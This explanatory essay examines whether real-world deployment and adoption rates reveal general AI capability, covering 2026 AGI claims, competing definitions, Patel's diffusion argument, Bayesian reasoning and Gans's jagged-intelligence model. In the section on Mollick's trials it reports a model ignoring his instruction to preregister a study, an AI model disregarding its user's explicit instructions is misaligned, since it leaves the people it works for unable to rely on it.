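# What deployment experience reveals about the general capability of AI systems

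## What general capability means, and why business use might reveal it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The term began with a small group of researchers who, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, kept hoping to build thinking machines through the lean years of the 1990s. By 2026 companies were paying large sums for AI systems, and that autumn the president of a leading developer and the head of its chip supplier both said that AGI was here.

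General capability is how wide a range of tasks an AI system can do well, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Deployment, meaning the use of a system in an organisation's real work, seems an obvious place to check claims about general capability. The work is not designed as a test, difficult cases come up without warning, and somebody loses money when the system fails. Whether deployment can settle such a claim depends first on what the people making it meant by the term.

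### The claims of autumn 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On a call with journalists, its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that he stopped short of an official declaration and described AGI as having become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that he tied the start of an "AGI era" to computer use, the model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was less definite about the date and said the threshold most people have in mind might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. The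 closest he came to a criterion in that interview was a system that can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic output, and a system could meet either standard without meeting the other.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Tribune printed the text of the post in *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. The post contains the number of Nvidia chips behind Astra, a timeline of OpenAI's models, congratulations, and the number of chips to come, but no definition of AGI. In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* At some point before the September post, he had also called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's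 *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. If AGI existed by March, it could not have arrived with a model released in September unless the meaning of the term changed in between.

Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly has one. That does not make his statement false, but without a definition of AGI, readers can examine little besides his motive.

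The AGI Society, a body of researchers with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The Society noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted empirical test. It then compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten very different tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Nobody had tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The Society also distinguished what one model can do from what a company's models can do between them. In the same days, OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a different and stronger internal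 model had produced it, so it was not evidence of what Astra could do.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised a more basic objection in the same article. She argued that a high score establishes strong performance on one benchmark, but that without a stable definition of AGI there is no standard for judging whether a model has reached it. According to The Next Web (2026), even the ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 supplied Astra's most quoted score, declined to call the model AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet.

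Marcus had replied that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions", but Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, complained that Marcus himself keeps changing his criteria for AGI. Marcus had helped write a definition based on a battery of cognitive abilities, then turned to his list of ten tasks, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser contrasts this with the view of Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Each of them could accept every published score for Astra without changing his opinion, which suggests that they disagree about what "AGI" means at least as much as about the model.

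### Mollick's trials

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, defined AGI in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2026, after early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He took it to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he concedes, most actual jobs, in which the computer is one part among many. He judged that AI had "almost" met this narrower standard.

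Mollick set the model tasks from unrelated fields. It turned a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a games console at the first attempt. He knew of no public instructions for this, and the model worked out the controls by reading the code of two apps. He then told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were funding or designing. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the same work.

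The scholarly tasks went less smoothly. Fable rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on each of 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game. Each repair took minutes, but the model detected none of these problems itself. Fable also wrote a paper on government fees for registering a company. In its results, registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about as much when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. The draft ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. It had not preregistered the study, though Mollick had told it to, and no human has fully checked the results.

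This is decent evidence of breadth, even though Mollick chose the tasks and did most of the grading himself. It is much weaker evidence that the model can do a firm's work. He stopped the business trial before launch because he worried that the model would take people's money and give them too little in return. He does not know how well it would have handled the complexity of sales and marketing, which is the work a firm would be paying for.

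### Three definitions, and a system that only does invoices

The charter of OpenAI reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, separates two requirements in this: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every step. (The word is "most". Forlini paraphrases an OpenAI definition with "all", which would be a far higher bar.)

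Under the charter's definition, deployment is almost a direct measure of general capability. Economically valuable work is roughly work that somebody pays for, so a full tally of the jobs that AI does better than people, weighted by value, would show whether AI meets the definition. Johnson objects in Information Age that the weights depend on labour markets, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward. The threshold could therefore move even if no AI system changed. The charter also refers to "systems" in the plural, so a thousand programs, each better than people at one job, might together meet the definition without any of them being general. OpenAI has its own benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but it was missing from the launch materials, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

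In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade performance and generality separately. The performance scale runs from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better) through "Competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "Expert" (the 90th percentile) and "Virtuoso" (the 99th) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Generality is either narrow, for a clearly bounded task or set of tasks, or general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. They class the chess program Stockfish as narrow and Superhuman, and the chatbots of 2023 as general and Emerging. Morris and colleagues also argue that a system should be graded on what it can do, whether or not it is deployed, because law, custom or caution may keep a capable system out of use. On this view, business use can reveal ability, but a lack of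 business use is not enough to show that a system is incapable.

François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), does not measure skill at all. For him intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. Stripped of its weighting terms, his formula is an average over tasks of one ratio:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

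In Chollet's definition of intelligence, the numerator is larger the less a task resembles those the system has already seen. The denominator grows with what the developer built in and what the system has practised. Two systems with identical skill can therefore score very differently if one needed a million examples and the other ten. Chollet defines intelligence this way because a developer can increase skill by adding data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Under this definition, deployment records are nearly useless unless they come with a description of how the system was prepared.

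Suppose a company sells a system that processes invoices better than any clerk, never needs help, and can do nothing else. It does not meet the charter's definition, because it covers only one task out of all economically valuable work. If ten thousand firms buy it, revenue multiplies, but the system still covers only that task. Morris and colleagues would classify it as Superhuman Narrow AI both before and after those sales. Chollet could not score it from its performance on invoices alone, because his measure depends on how much training it needed. If the developer trained it on fifty million invoices, its score would be close to zero. If it learned from a manual and a dozen samples, its efficiency on that task would be extraordinary, but its inability to learn other paperwork the same way would need explaining.

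### What one success at work can reflect

If a firm used a more flexible system in the same accounts department and called it a success after a year, that judgment could reflect at least four different properties.

The system may have depth, handling the hardest invoices, with disputed amounts and three currencies, as well as the easy ones. It may have breadth, the range of different tasks on which it reaches a given standard, so that it also chases late payers and reconciles bank statements. It may show transfer, which is success on a new kind of task without new training or engineering for it, such as filling in the firm's first customs declaration. Or it may learn on the job, making lasting improvements from experience in the role, so that by the sixth month it flags duplicate bills from a supplier that always bills twice.

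Readers cannot distinguish depth, breadth, transfer and learning from a line in an annual report. Measuring depth requires error rates by difficulty, and measuring breadth requires a list of tasks judged by a common standard. Transfer is harder to establish, because it requires knowing what the vendor's engineers did before the system received a new kind of task, such as a customs form. Measuring learning requires comparing the first month with the sixth while the model stays the same, but vendors often replace their models before that comparison can be made.

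People also disagree about what should count as learning on the job. Current systems mostly remember by writing notes and reading them later. Brockman told Stratechery that this has gone further than anyone had reason to expect, and that it matters little whether memory sits in notes or in the model's weights so long as the system adapts. A firm may well agree with him if the notes work. Others think current systems are seriously deficient at learning on the job, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats this as a main reason businesses get less from AI than from a new employee.

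Breadth is also uneven. Mollick calls this jaggedness, meaning that a system is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. In April 2025 he called the models of the day a "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025), superhuman at some tasks but so unreliable at others that it took human expertise to know which was which. By November 2026 he thought that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explained the unevenness, and that it had become harder to describe. Astra's results look jagged too. In figures that the AGI Society collected, OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step workflows. The two percentages are not on the same scale, but few people would have expected the mathematics score to be the higher one.

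A system's weak spots matter more to a business than its average performance. According to Velikov's summary of Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, a system that fails at a single critical sub-task cannot automate the whole workflow, however good it is at the rest. For example, an accounts system that does everything except recognise a fraudulent change of bank details still needs a clerk to check those changes. A failed deployment may therefore come from one small gap in a very capable system, and does not by itself show that the system is generally weak.

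### The model and the system around it

Brockman and Huang made their claims about a model, the trained network that turns an input into an output. Companies always deploy a model inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and people usually check the output. A firm's experience therefore reflects the combined performance of the model, the harness and any human checking.

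The harness can change results a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard stressed that nothing about the model had changed. At work, the harness can either improve or worsen results. Brockman told Stratechery that until recently a model could reach only software for which somebody had written a connector, so many programs were out of bounds whatever the model's ability. If a firm saw AI succeed in only three applications, the reason may have been that its connectors did not reach the others. A new model can also look weaker than it is in an old harness. Brockman said that some of the written instructions OpenAI had built up over the year to guide its models now make Astra perform worse.

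Human checks mostly make a model look more capable than it is. If the model gets 92 out of 100 invoices right and a clerk corrects six of the eight mistakes, the firm sees 98 correct invoices and may credit the model with all of them.

The word "agent" adds to the confusion. In business, it commonly means an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition. They point out that a system that calls a tool, one that independently pursues a multi-step objective, and one that adapts over time may all be called agents. They treat learning and autonomy as separate dimensions. When a company announces that it has deployed agents, readers learn little about which of these it has.

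### What each kind of evidence observes

Sales figures show what customers will pay for a product, but the model is only one part of that product. Usage logs show which tasks people bring to a system, but seldom whether the answers were good. Employment records show whom firms hire and dismiss, which they do for many reasons. Surveys record how managers and workers believe AI affects their business, while case reports describe projects that a company or its supplier chose to make public. In field experiments, researchers give AI to some workers and not others, which isolates its effect on output, though normally in one job at one firm. Tests built from paid work compare the system's results with those of professionals on the same assignments, but leave out colleagues, changing instructions and most of the consequences. Abstract tests use puzzles the system has not seen before, so they measure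 transfer more directly than sales figures do, but they are further from any actual job. Capability indices combine many test scores into a single number, which can rise without showing where the gaps are.

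## Does slow adoption show that capability is missing?

Sales and usage records can count for or against general capability only once somebody has said what they would look like if the capability existed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a definite prediction of this kind. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI systems able to work as people do would spread through firms very quickly, so their limited use outside programming shows that the ability is missing. His argument has five steps:

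1. An AI system that could do a knowledge worker's job would be easier for a firm to take on than a person.
2. Firms take on people constantly, despite the trouble and expense.
3. Such a system would therefore spread fast, and firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for it.
4. AI developers earn nothing close to that.
5. Current systems therefore lack the capability.

Patel argues mainly for premise 1. He says a human-level system could read a company's whole message history and document store in minutes, and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had already learned. It would also remove the risk from hiring. Employers cannot easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is costly, but they could order another copy of a model that had already worked well. Patel borrows Steven Byrnes's question about how skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy straight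 away, and argues that AGI could do whatever they do.

For premises 3 and 4, he compares the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year with AI developers' revenue, which he put at roughly one ten-thousandth of that. This overstated the gap even then. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, early in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive told him that Anthropic alone had reached nine to ten billion dollars a year. But the argument would work equally well with a thousandfold gap.

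Step 5 can mean two things. The modest reading is that nobody yet sells an AI that could replace a typical office worker. Amodei accepts this. He said he did not believe AI was basically at AGI, and that everyone in Washington would know if a data centre held the equivalent of a country of geniuses. The bolder reading is that diffusion, the ordinarily slow spread of a technology through firms, explains little of why companies do not use today's systems more. Patel calls the diffusion explanation "cope". But premises 1 to 3 do not support the bolder reading, because they describe a worker who needs no help settling in. Current systems need a great deal of help, so the ordinary delays of diffusion could explain their slow spread.

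Patel also uses the revenue gap to revise what he means by AGI. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It did not, and he concludes that his old definition was too narrow. One revision is reasonable, but if the definition changes every time revenue falls short of expectations, premise 3 becomes true by definition and we can no longer learn anything about the models from the argument.

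### Which capability is missing

The five steps lead to the conclusion that something is missing, but they don't identify what. Patel had given his answer six months earlier in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), based on his own use of language models rather than on revenue. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools around the models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. These are short tasks with text going in and text coming out, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. His human editors became extremely good by noticing what worked and adjusting. The models also improved within a session, and began to make good suggestions for the next paragraph after he had rewritten several of theirs, but they lost all of that improvement when the session ended.

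Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending the student away at the first mistake, and passing written notes to the next student. No notes would be good enough. For the same reason, he thought more data would not turn the models of mid-2025 into employees.

In the December essay, Patel adds an argument based on how developers spend their money. They buy practice environments in which a model rehearses particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, and receives a score. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this rehearsal is pointless, and if they will not, AGI is not imminent. He grants that it makes sense to train models to use common tools once, centrally, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one employer. A biologist told him that her work included judging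 whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained for that. Patel argues that nobody would build a separate training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, whereas a person can learn such tasks without one.

Amodei rejects the dilemma. He says developers use practice environments to help models generalise, not to cover each skill, just as they don't train on text to cover each sentence. GPT-1, an early language model trained on a narrow body of writing, generalised poorly. Its successor generalised much better because its training text came from across the internet. He expects the same from a wide enough range of practice tasks. If he is right, buying an Excel environment does not show that models cannot learn.

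In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calls this an open empirical question and gives a reason for doubt. Progress on computer use had been slow even though success is easy to check. He attributes this partly to the difficulty of practice. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a program, but Amazon will not let a thousand agents practice on its checkout. Developers can build a copy of a shop, but they cannot build a copy of an election or a court case and replay it until the model wins.

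Others who think a capability is missing disagree about which one. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, collects responses to the June essay. In one, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that something other than learning was the limit on most useful tasks. In software engineering, the models of 2025 could not match people given three hours, and Greenblatt thought this was usually because the models were poor agents or were confused. Amodei said that customers who use AI for programming seldom complain that the model is new to the company. Patel answered that a codebase is a written memory of the work, which most jobs lack. Either weakness would lead to low revenue, so we can't tell from low revenue which one is responsible.

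Predictions also differed on how soon learning would come. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

### Patel's change of forecast

In June 2025 Patel said he would accept an even bet that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing the missing invoices. He would accept the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. In December he expected AGI in "the next decade or two". He also predicted that by 2030 AI models would earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work.

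On 13 November 2026 he changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He cites the surge of AI results in mathematics and an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before. He argues that AI research is like mathematics in that a system can try many ideas and check which ones work, so automated research could fit years of progress into one. In December 2025 he had held nearly the opposite view, finding it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI.

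Patel's view of existing systems has hardly changed. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that AIs are currently worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot be his video editor. (The proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a different model.) Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Patel's math example is clean work, and his video editing example is messy. So a person can think firms are right to find today's AI inadequate and still expect superhuman AI within four years. Adoption is much weaker evidence about future systems than about the ones firms have had time to adopt.

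### Rebuilding the factory

The economic historian Paul David gave the classic example of slow diffusion in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. American power stations were selling electricity by the early 1880s, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in the country's factories, and their share did not pass half until about 1920. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged, including the overhead shafts and belts that drove the machines. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But owners whose old factories were still serviceable had little reason to tear them down.

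David's history counts against premise 3. A technology can work well and still take forty years to spread, because its buyers have to rebuild around it. This is a good explanation of why firms get less than they hoped from the AI they have.

It fits a human-level AI worker less well. Such a worker could step into a job designed for a person, just as the first large electric motors took the place of steam engines. Reorganising the firm would make the worker more valuable later, but the employer could save on wages from the first month. Existing staff could still delay adoption, as existing factories did, because a firm with competent employees has contracts, loyalties and severance costs, and might use AI only to fill vacancies. But firms hire constantly, as premise 2 says, so even filling jobs this way would not take forty years.

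*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes a related delay. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also spends heavily on redesigning its processes and retraining its people. National accounts largely miss the assets this spending creates, so measured productivity growth is too low while firms are building them and too high when they pay off. When the three economists corrected for the assets that accompany computer hardware and software, their estimate of US productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 per cent above the official level.

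The J-curve is a strong reply to anyone who infers from weak productivity statistics that AI is weak. But Patel's premise 4 is about what customers pay developers, and a firm at the bottom of the J-curve has already bought the product. The J-curve could explain low revenue only if the cost of reorganising deters firms from buying at all, and an AI worker that could onboard itself would spare them much of that cost.

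### Delays that even a perfect recruit would meet

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads only as fast as people and institutions change, and that its transformative economic effects will take decades. Their case is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital with that experience will test the next system slowly even if it is excellent, because the hospital cannot know that in advance.

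This undermines premise 1 as well as premise 3. Patel imagines firms ordering copies of a vetted model, but in a hospital the vetting is the slow part. A nurse also has a licence and can lose it, whereas somebody else has to answer for an AI's mistakes. Byrnes's immigrants face the same delay, since a capable surgeon trained abroad may still spend years qualifying to operate. But most office work needs no licence, so while liability could keep AI out of operating theatres for a decade, it would not explain why AI isn't running marketing departments.

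Amodei described the delays at more ordinary firms. He said developers at a large company can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as easily as developers at a start-up, but start-ups still adopt each new product many months before a big enterprise such as a food seller. The enterprise has to put the purchase through legal, security and compliance checks. Its leaders then have to explain the product to people two levels below them and plan a rollout to 3,000 developers. Both kinds of firm can buy the same model, so its ability alone is unlikely to explain why the enterprise adopts it later. Amodei's company sells the product and he gave no figures, but his comparison is better evidence for a delay than an analogy with electric motors.

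This is also evidence that the lag between capability and revenue is fairly short. Amodei guessed that trillions in revenue would arrive a year or two after AI reached the level of his "country of geniuses", and he was sceptical that it could take as long as five. Patel allowed for a slight slowdown, so he and Amodei differ by a few years on this point, while Narayanan and Kapoor differ from both by decades.

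In the interview, Amodei also described a delay that comes mainly from the supply of computing, not from customers' habits. Data centres take a year or two to build, and a developer has to order them before it knows what it will earn. He said that if Anthropic committed to a trillion dollars a year of computing and its revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, so it orders less than it could use if everything went well. Even if every firm wanted a human-level AI worker, the system would still need chips to run on, and its developer could not sell trillions of dollars of labour in the first year. Premise 3 leaves out this limit on supply. A shortage of computing would be easy to recognise, because customers would face high prices and waiting lists.

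Developers' revenue can also be lower than the value their systems provide. If several developers sold equally good AI workers, competition would push prices towards the cost of running them, and customers would keep most of the gain. Patel also notes in the December essay that the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing a model with the median worker overestimates what it can earn. This point counts against the essay's own inference, because a system that only matched the median skilled adult in each kind of non-physical work would be "Competent" and general on the scale of Morris and colleagues, but might still earn much less than its share of the wage bill.

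However, when existing companies are slow to adopt AI, new firms can use it to compete with them. If AI could do the whole of a bookkeeper's job, a start-up could sell accounts prepared by AI, and its clients would not have to reorganise or train anyone. Human-level AI would make such firms cheap to start, so the habits of large companies can explain a lag of a few years much better than a lag of decades.

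### Capability that users leave idle

Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) that he has basically never disagreed with Patel as much as on diffusion. He thinks most people "barely scratch the surface" of what current systems can do, and that even the best users miss a lot. This unused ability is commonly called capability overhang. He says the main obstacle to the adoption of Claude Code is persuading people to install it.

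Mowshowitz imagines that developers stop making new frontier models today. If slow diffusion were only an excuse for missing capability, use should soon level off. He expects instead that, given ten years to adapt to the systems of early 2026, people would automate a majority of the tasks that white-collar workers do on computers. Patel had considered nearly the same case in June 2025 and predicted that less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. These forecasts are closer than they look, because one counts tasks and the other counts jobs, and better models had appeared in between. A firm could automate half of every employee's tasks without dismissing anyone, if it had enough other work for them.

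In his reply to the June essay, Mowshowitz had also attacked the comparison with human recruits. Firms spend enormous sums making people useful. A doctor needs a degree, medical school and years of residency, and in many jobs a new employee loses the firm money for years. He accepts an AI model's estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work. Patel's hundred hours of tinkering are very little by comparison. Mowshowitz suggests giving the model a set of Patel's past edits at the start of each session, and adding code comments that explain why an optimisation should stay. He adds that most firms are right not to invest much in adapting AI while models improve so quickly. Rapid progress could therefore be one cause of slow adoption.

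This is a more convincing account of today's systems than Patel's claim that diffusion explains next to nothing, but it does less to weaken premise 1. Each of those remedies needs a person to notice the problem and arrange the fix, whereas a good recruit asks for the old edits without prompting. Some of the overhang is therefore ability that appears only when a skilled user supplies the rest. Mowshowitz replies that easy installation is irrelevant if people do not know what to set up. That is true of a tool but much less true of a worker that can find out for itself what needs doing, although somebody would still have to decide to take it on.

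### The number in dispute

How far slow adoption should change anyone's mind depends on two probabilities: how likely it is if current systems are not general, and how likely it is if they are. Bayes' rule combines them with whatever odds a person started from:

odds against generality afterwards = odds against generality before × P(slow | not general) ÷ P(slow | general)

How strongly slow adoption counts against generality depends on how likely it would be if AI systems were general. Suppose someone starts with even odds and thinks slow adoption is 90 per cent likely if the systems are not general. If they think it is 30 per cent likely when the systems are general, the odds against generality become 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 per cent. If they think it is 80 per cent likely, the odds are only 1.125 to 1, or about 53 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on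 every revenue figure and still reach these different conclusions. Most of the dispute over diffusion is about whether the chance of slow adoption with general systems is nearer 30 or 80 per cent.

The chance that a general system would still be adopted slowly should fall as the system gets older. Few large firms could have reorganised a department around Astra in the three months after its release, so slow adoption was close to certain whether or not Astra is general, and it is almost no evidence either way. After five years, the longest lag that Amodei would consider, the chance might be 5 per cent, and continued slow adoption would count 18 to 1 against generality. A new model does not always face the full delay again, since a firm that has approved one version can often switch to the next without repeating every check. Even so, the models behind the revenue that Patel cited in December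 2025 had been available for far less than five years.

The number also depends on what "general" means. For a worker that onboards itself, 30 per cent seems closer than 80 after two or three years, because the main remaining delays would come from chips, licences and caution. For a system that does a wide range of tasks well once somebody has set it up, 80 per cent is easy to believe, because the system would face every delay that slowed adoption of the electric motor. Slow adoption is therefore fair evidence that nobody has built Patel's ideal employee, but poor evidence that current systems lack breadth.

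Counting more firms adds little evidence. If ten thousand companies hold back for the same reason, such as unsettled law, they amount to roughly one observation, so it would be a mistake to multiply the ratio again for each of them.

### If adoption were fast

On the same figures, fast adoption would be evidence for generality. If slow adoption is 90 per cent likely without generality, fast adoption is 10 per cent likely without it. With generality, fast adoption is 70 per cent likely on Patel's side of the dispute, which would favour generality by 7 to 1, and 20 per cent likely on his critics' side, which would favour it by 2 to 1.

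Both ratios are too generous if "fast" means the growth that AI companies have already had. Firms also adopted spreadsheets quickly, and spreadsheets are not generally intelligent. Amodei reported that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. In the same conversation, he said that AGI had not arrived.

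If a system without generality has a 50 per cent chance of spreading fast, and a general one has a 70 per cent chance, fast adoption favours generality by only 1.4 to 1. But the chance that a system without generality spreads slowly also drops to 50 per cent, so slow adoption counts against generality by about 1.7 to 1 instead of Patel's 3 to 1. Anyone who dismisses booming sales because narrow tools can sell well therefore has to give up part of the case from disappointing sales too. If a general system has only the critics' 20 per cent chance of spreading fast, fast adoption would count against generality by 2.5 to 1, which would make sense only if general systems demanded more reorganisation than narrow ones.

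Adoption on the scale of premise 3 would be stronger evidence. No single-purpose product has ever earned trillions of dollars a year across unrelated occupations, and it is hard to see how AI could do so without great breadth. But it could do so without learning on the job. Developers might train a system for one occupation after another, with practice environments for each, until it could do thousands of jobs but still needed its developer's help to learn another. Amodei thinks existing methods are enough to generate trillions in revenue even if no model ever learns in a role as a person does.

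## Why success in one deployment need not carry over to the next

A firm considering an AI system can look up its scores on public benchmarks and ask how it has done for other customers. Both kinds of evidence can be accurate and still be poor guides, because each averages over a mix of tasks that differs from the firm's own. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) models this problem in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. His main result is that a firm loses more from errors than the benchmark suggests exactly when it relies on the system most for the tasks the system handles worst.

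### One system, three averages

Suppose an AI system handles letters for insurance companies. It succeeds on 95 per cent of drafting tasks, 90 per cent of look-ups (such as finding the date of a payment) and 40 per cent of exceptions, the cases the usual rules do not cover. The last three columns below show the same system and differ only in the mix of work.

| | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of Firm A's use | Share of Firm B's use |
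|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 95% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Look-ups | 90% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Exceptions | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| **Overall success** | | **87.5%** | **66%** | **92%** |

Firm A's staff deal with easy letters quickly, so half of what they hand over is exceptions, and its success rate is 21.5 points below the benchmark score. To see where those points went, write ℓ for the failure rate on one kind of task, b for that kind's share of the benchmark and d for its share of the firm's use. Then, adding up over all the kinds of task:

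deployment loss − benchmark loss = sum of (d − b) × ℓ

For Firm A, the extra exceptions add 0.4 × 60 = 24 points of failure, while its lighter use of drafting takes off 1.5 points and its lighter use of look-ups takes off 1 point. The sum is positive when the firm's extra weight falls mainly on tasks with high failure rates, which is Gans's condition. The sum is negative for Firm B, which hands over no exceptions and does better than the benchmark.

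The weights also affect which improvements look worth making. Raising success on drafting from 95 to 99 per cent adds 2 points to the benchmark score, and so does raising success on exceptions from 40 to 60 per cent. Firm A would gain 0.8 of a point from the first improvement and 10 points from the second.

Gans argues that public benchmarks do not show the value of such targeted fixes, and that providers should report performance by category so that each organisation can apply its own weights. Firm A could then have calculated its 66 per cent figure before signing a contract. But category scores help only if the categories are fine enough. If the benchmark's exceptions are late premiums and Firm A's are disputed deaths, the 40 per cent figure may be wrong for Firm A too. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) also treats benchmarks as a flawed guide to automation, and looks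 at tasks from a real job instead.

### Gaps between the things a model knows

Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers an account of where the unevenness comes from. Part of his motivation was a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The model has six assumptions:

1. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task x has a correct answer Y(x), which is a number.
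2. The answers follow a random walk along the line (a Brownian motion). The difference between two answers has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks, so neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers, but even a small move can change the answer.
3. The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points. These fall at random with an average density of λ, so the gaps between them average 1/λ, but some are much longer.
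4. Between two known points, the AI draws a straight line. Its expected squared error, σ²(x), is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them.
5. A user who relies on the AI for task x gains 1 − σ²(x)/q, and a user who does without it gains nothing. The letter q stands for tolerance of error, which is high where mistakes are cheap or easy to spot.
6. The user cannot see σ²(x) for the task at hand, only some overall measure of quality.

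Inside a gap of length X, the expected squared error averages X/6. A benchmark with one question from each gap would therefore give an average error of 1/(6λ). But if work arrives evenly along the line, more of it lands in the long gaps, because they take up more of the line. The average task sits in a gap of length 2/λ, twice the average gap length, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. The expected error therefore doubles to 1/(3λ).

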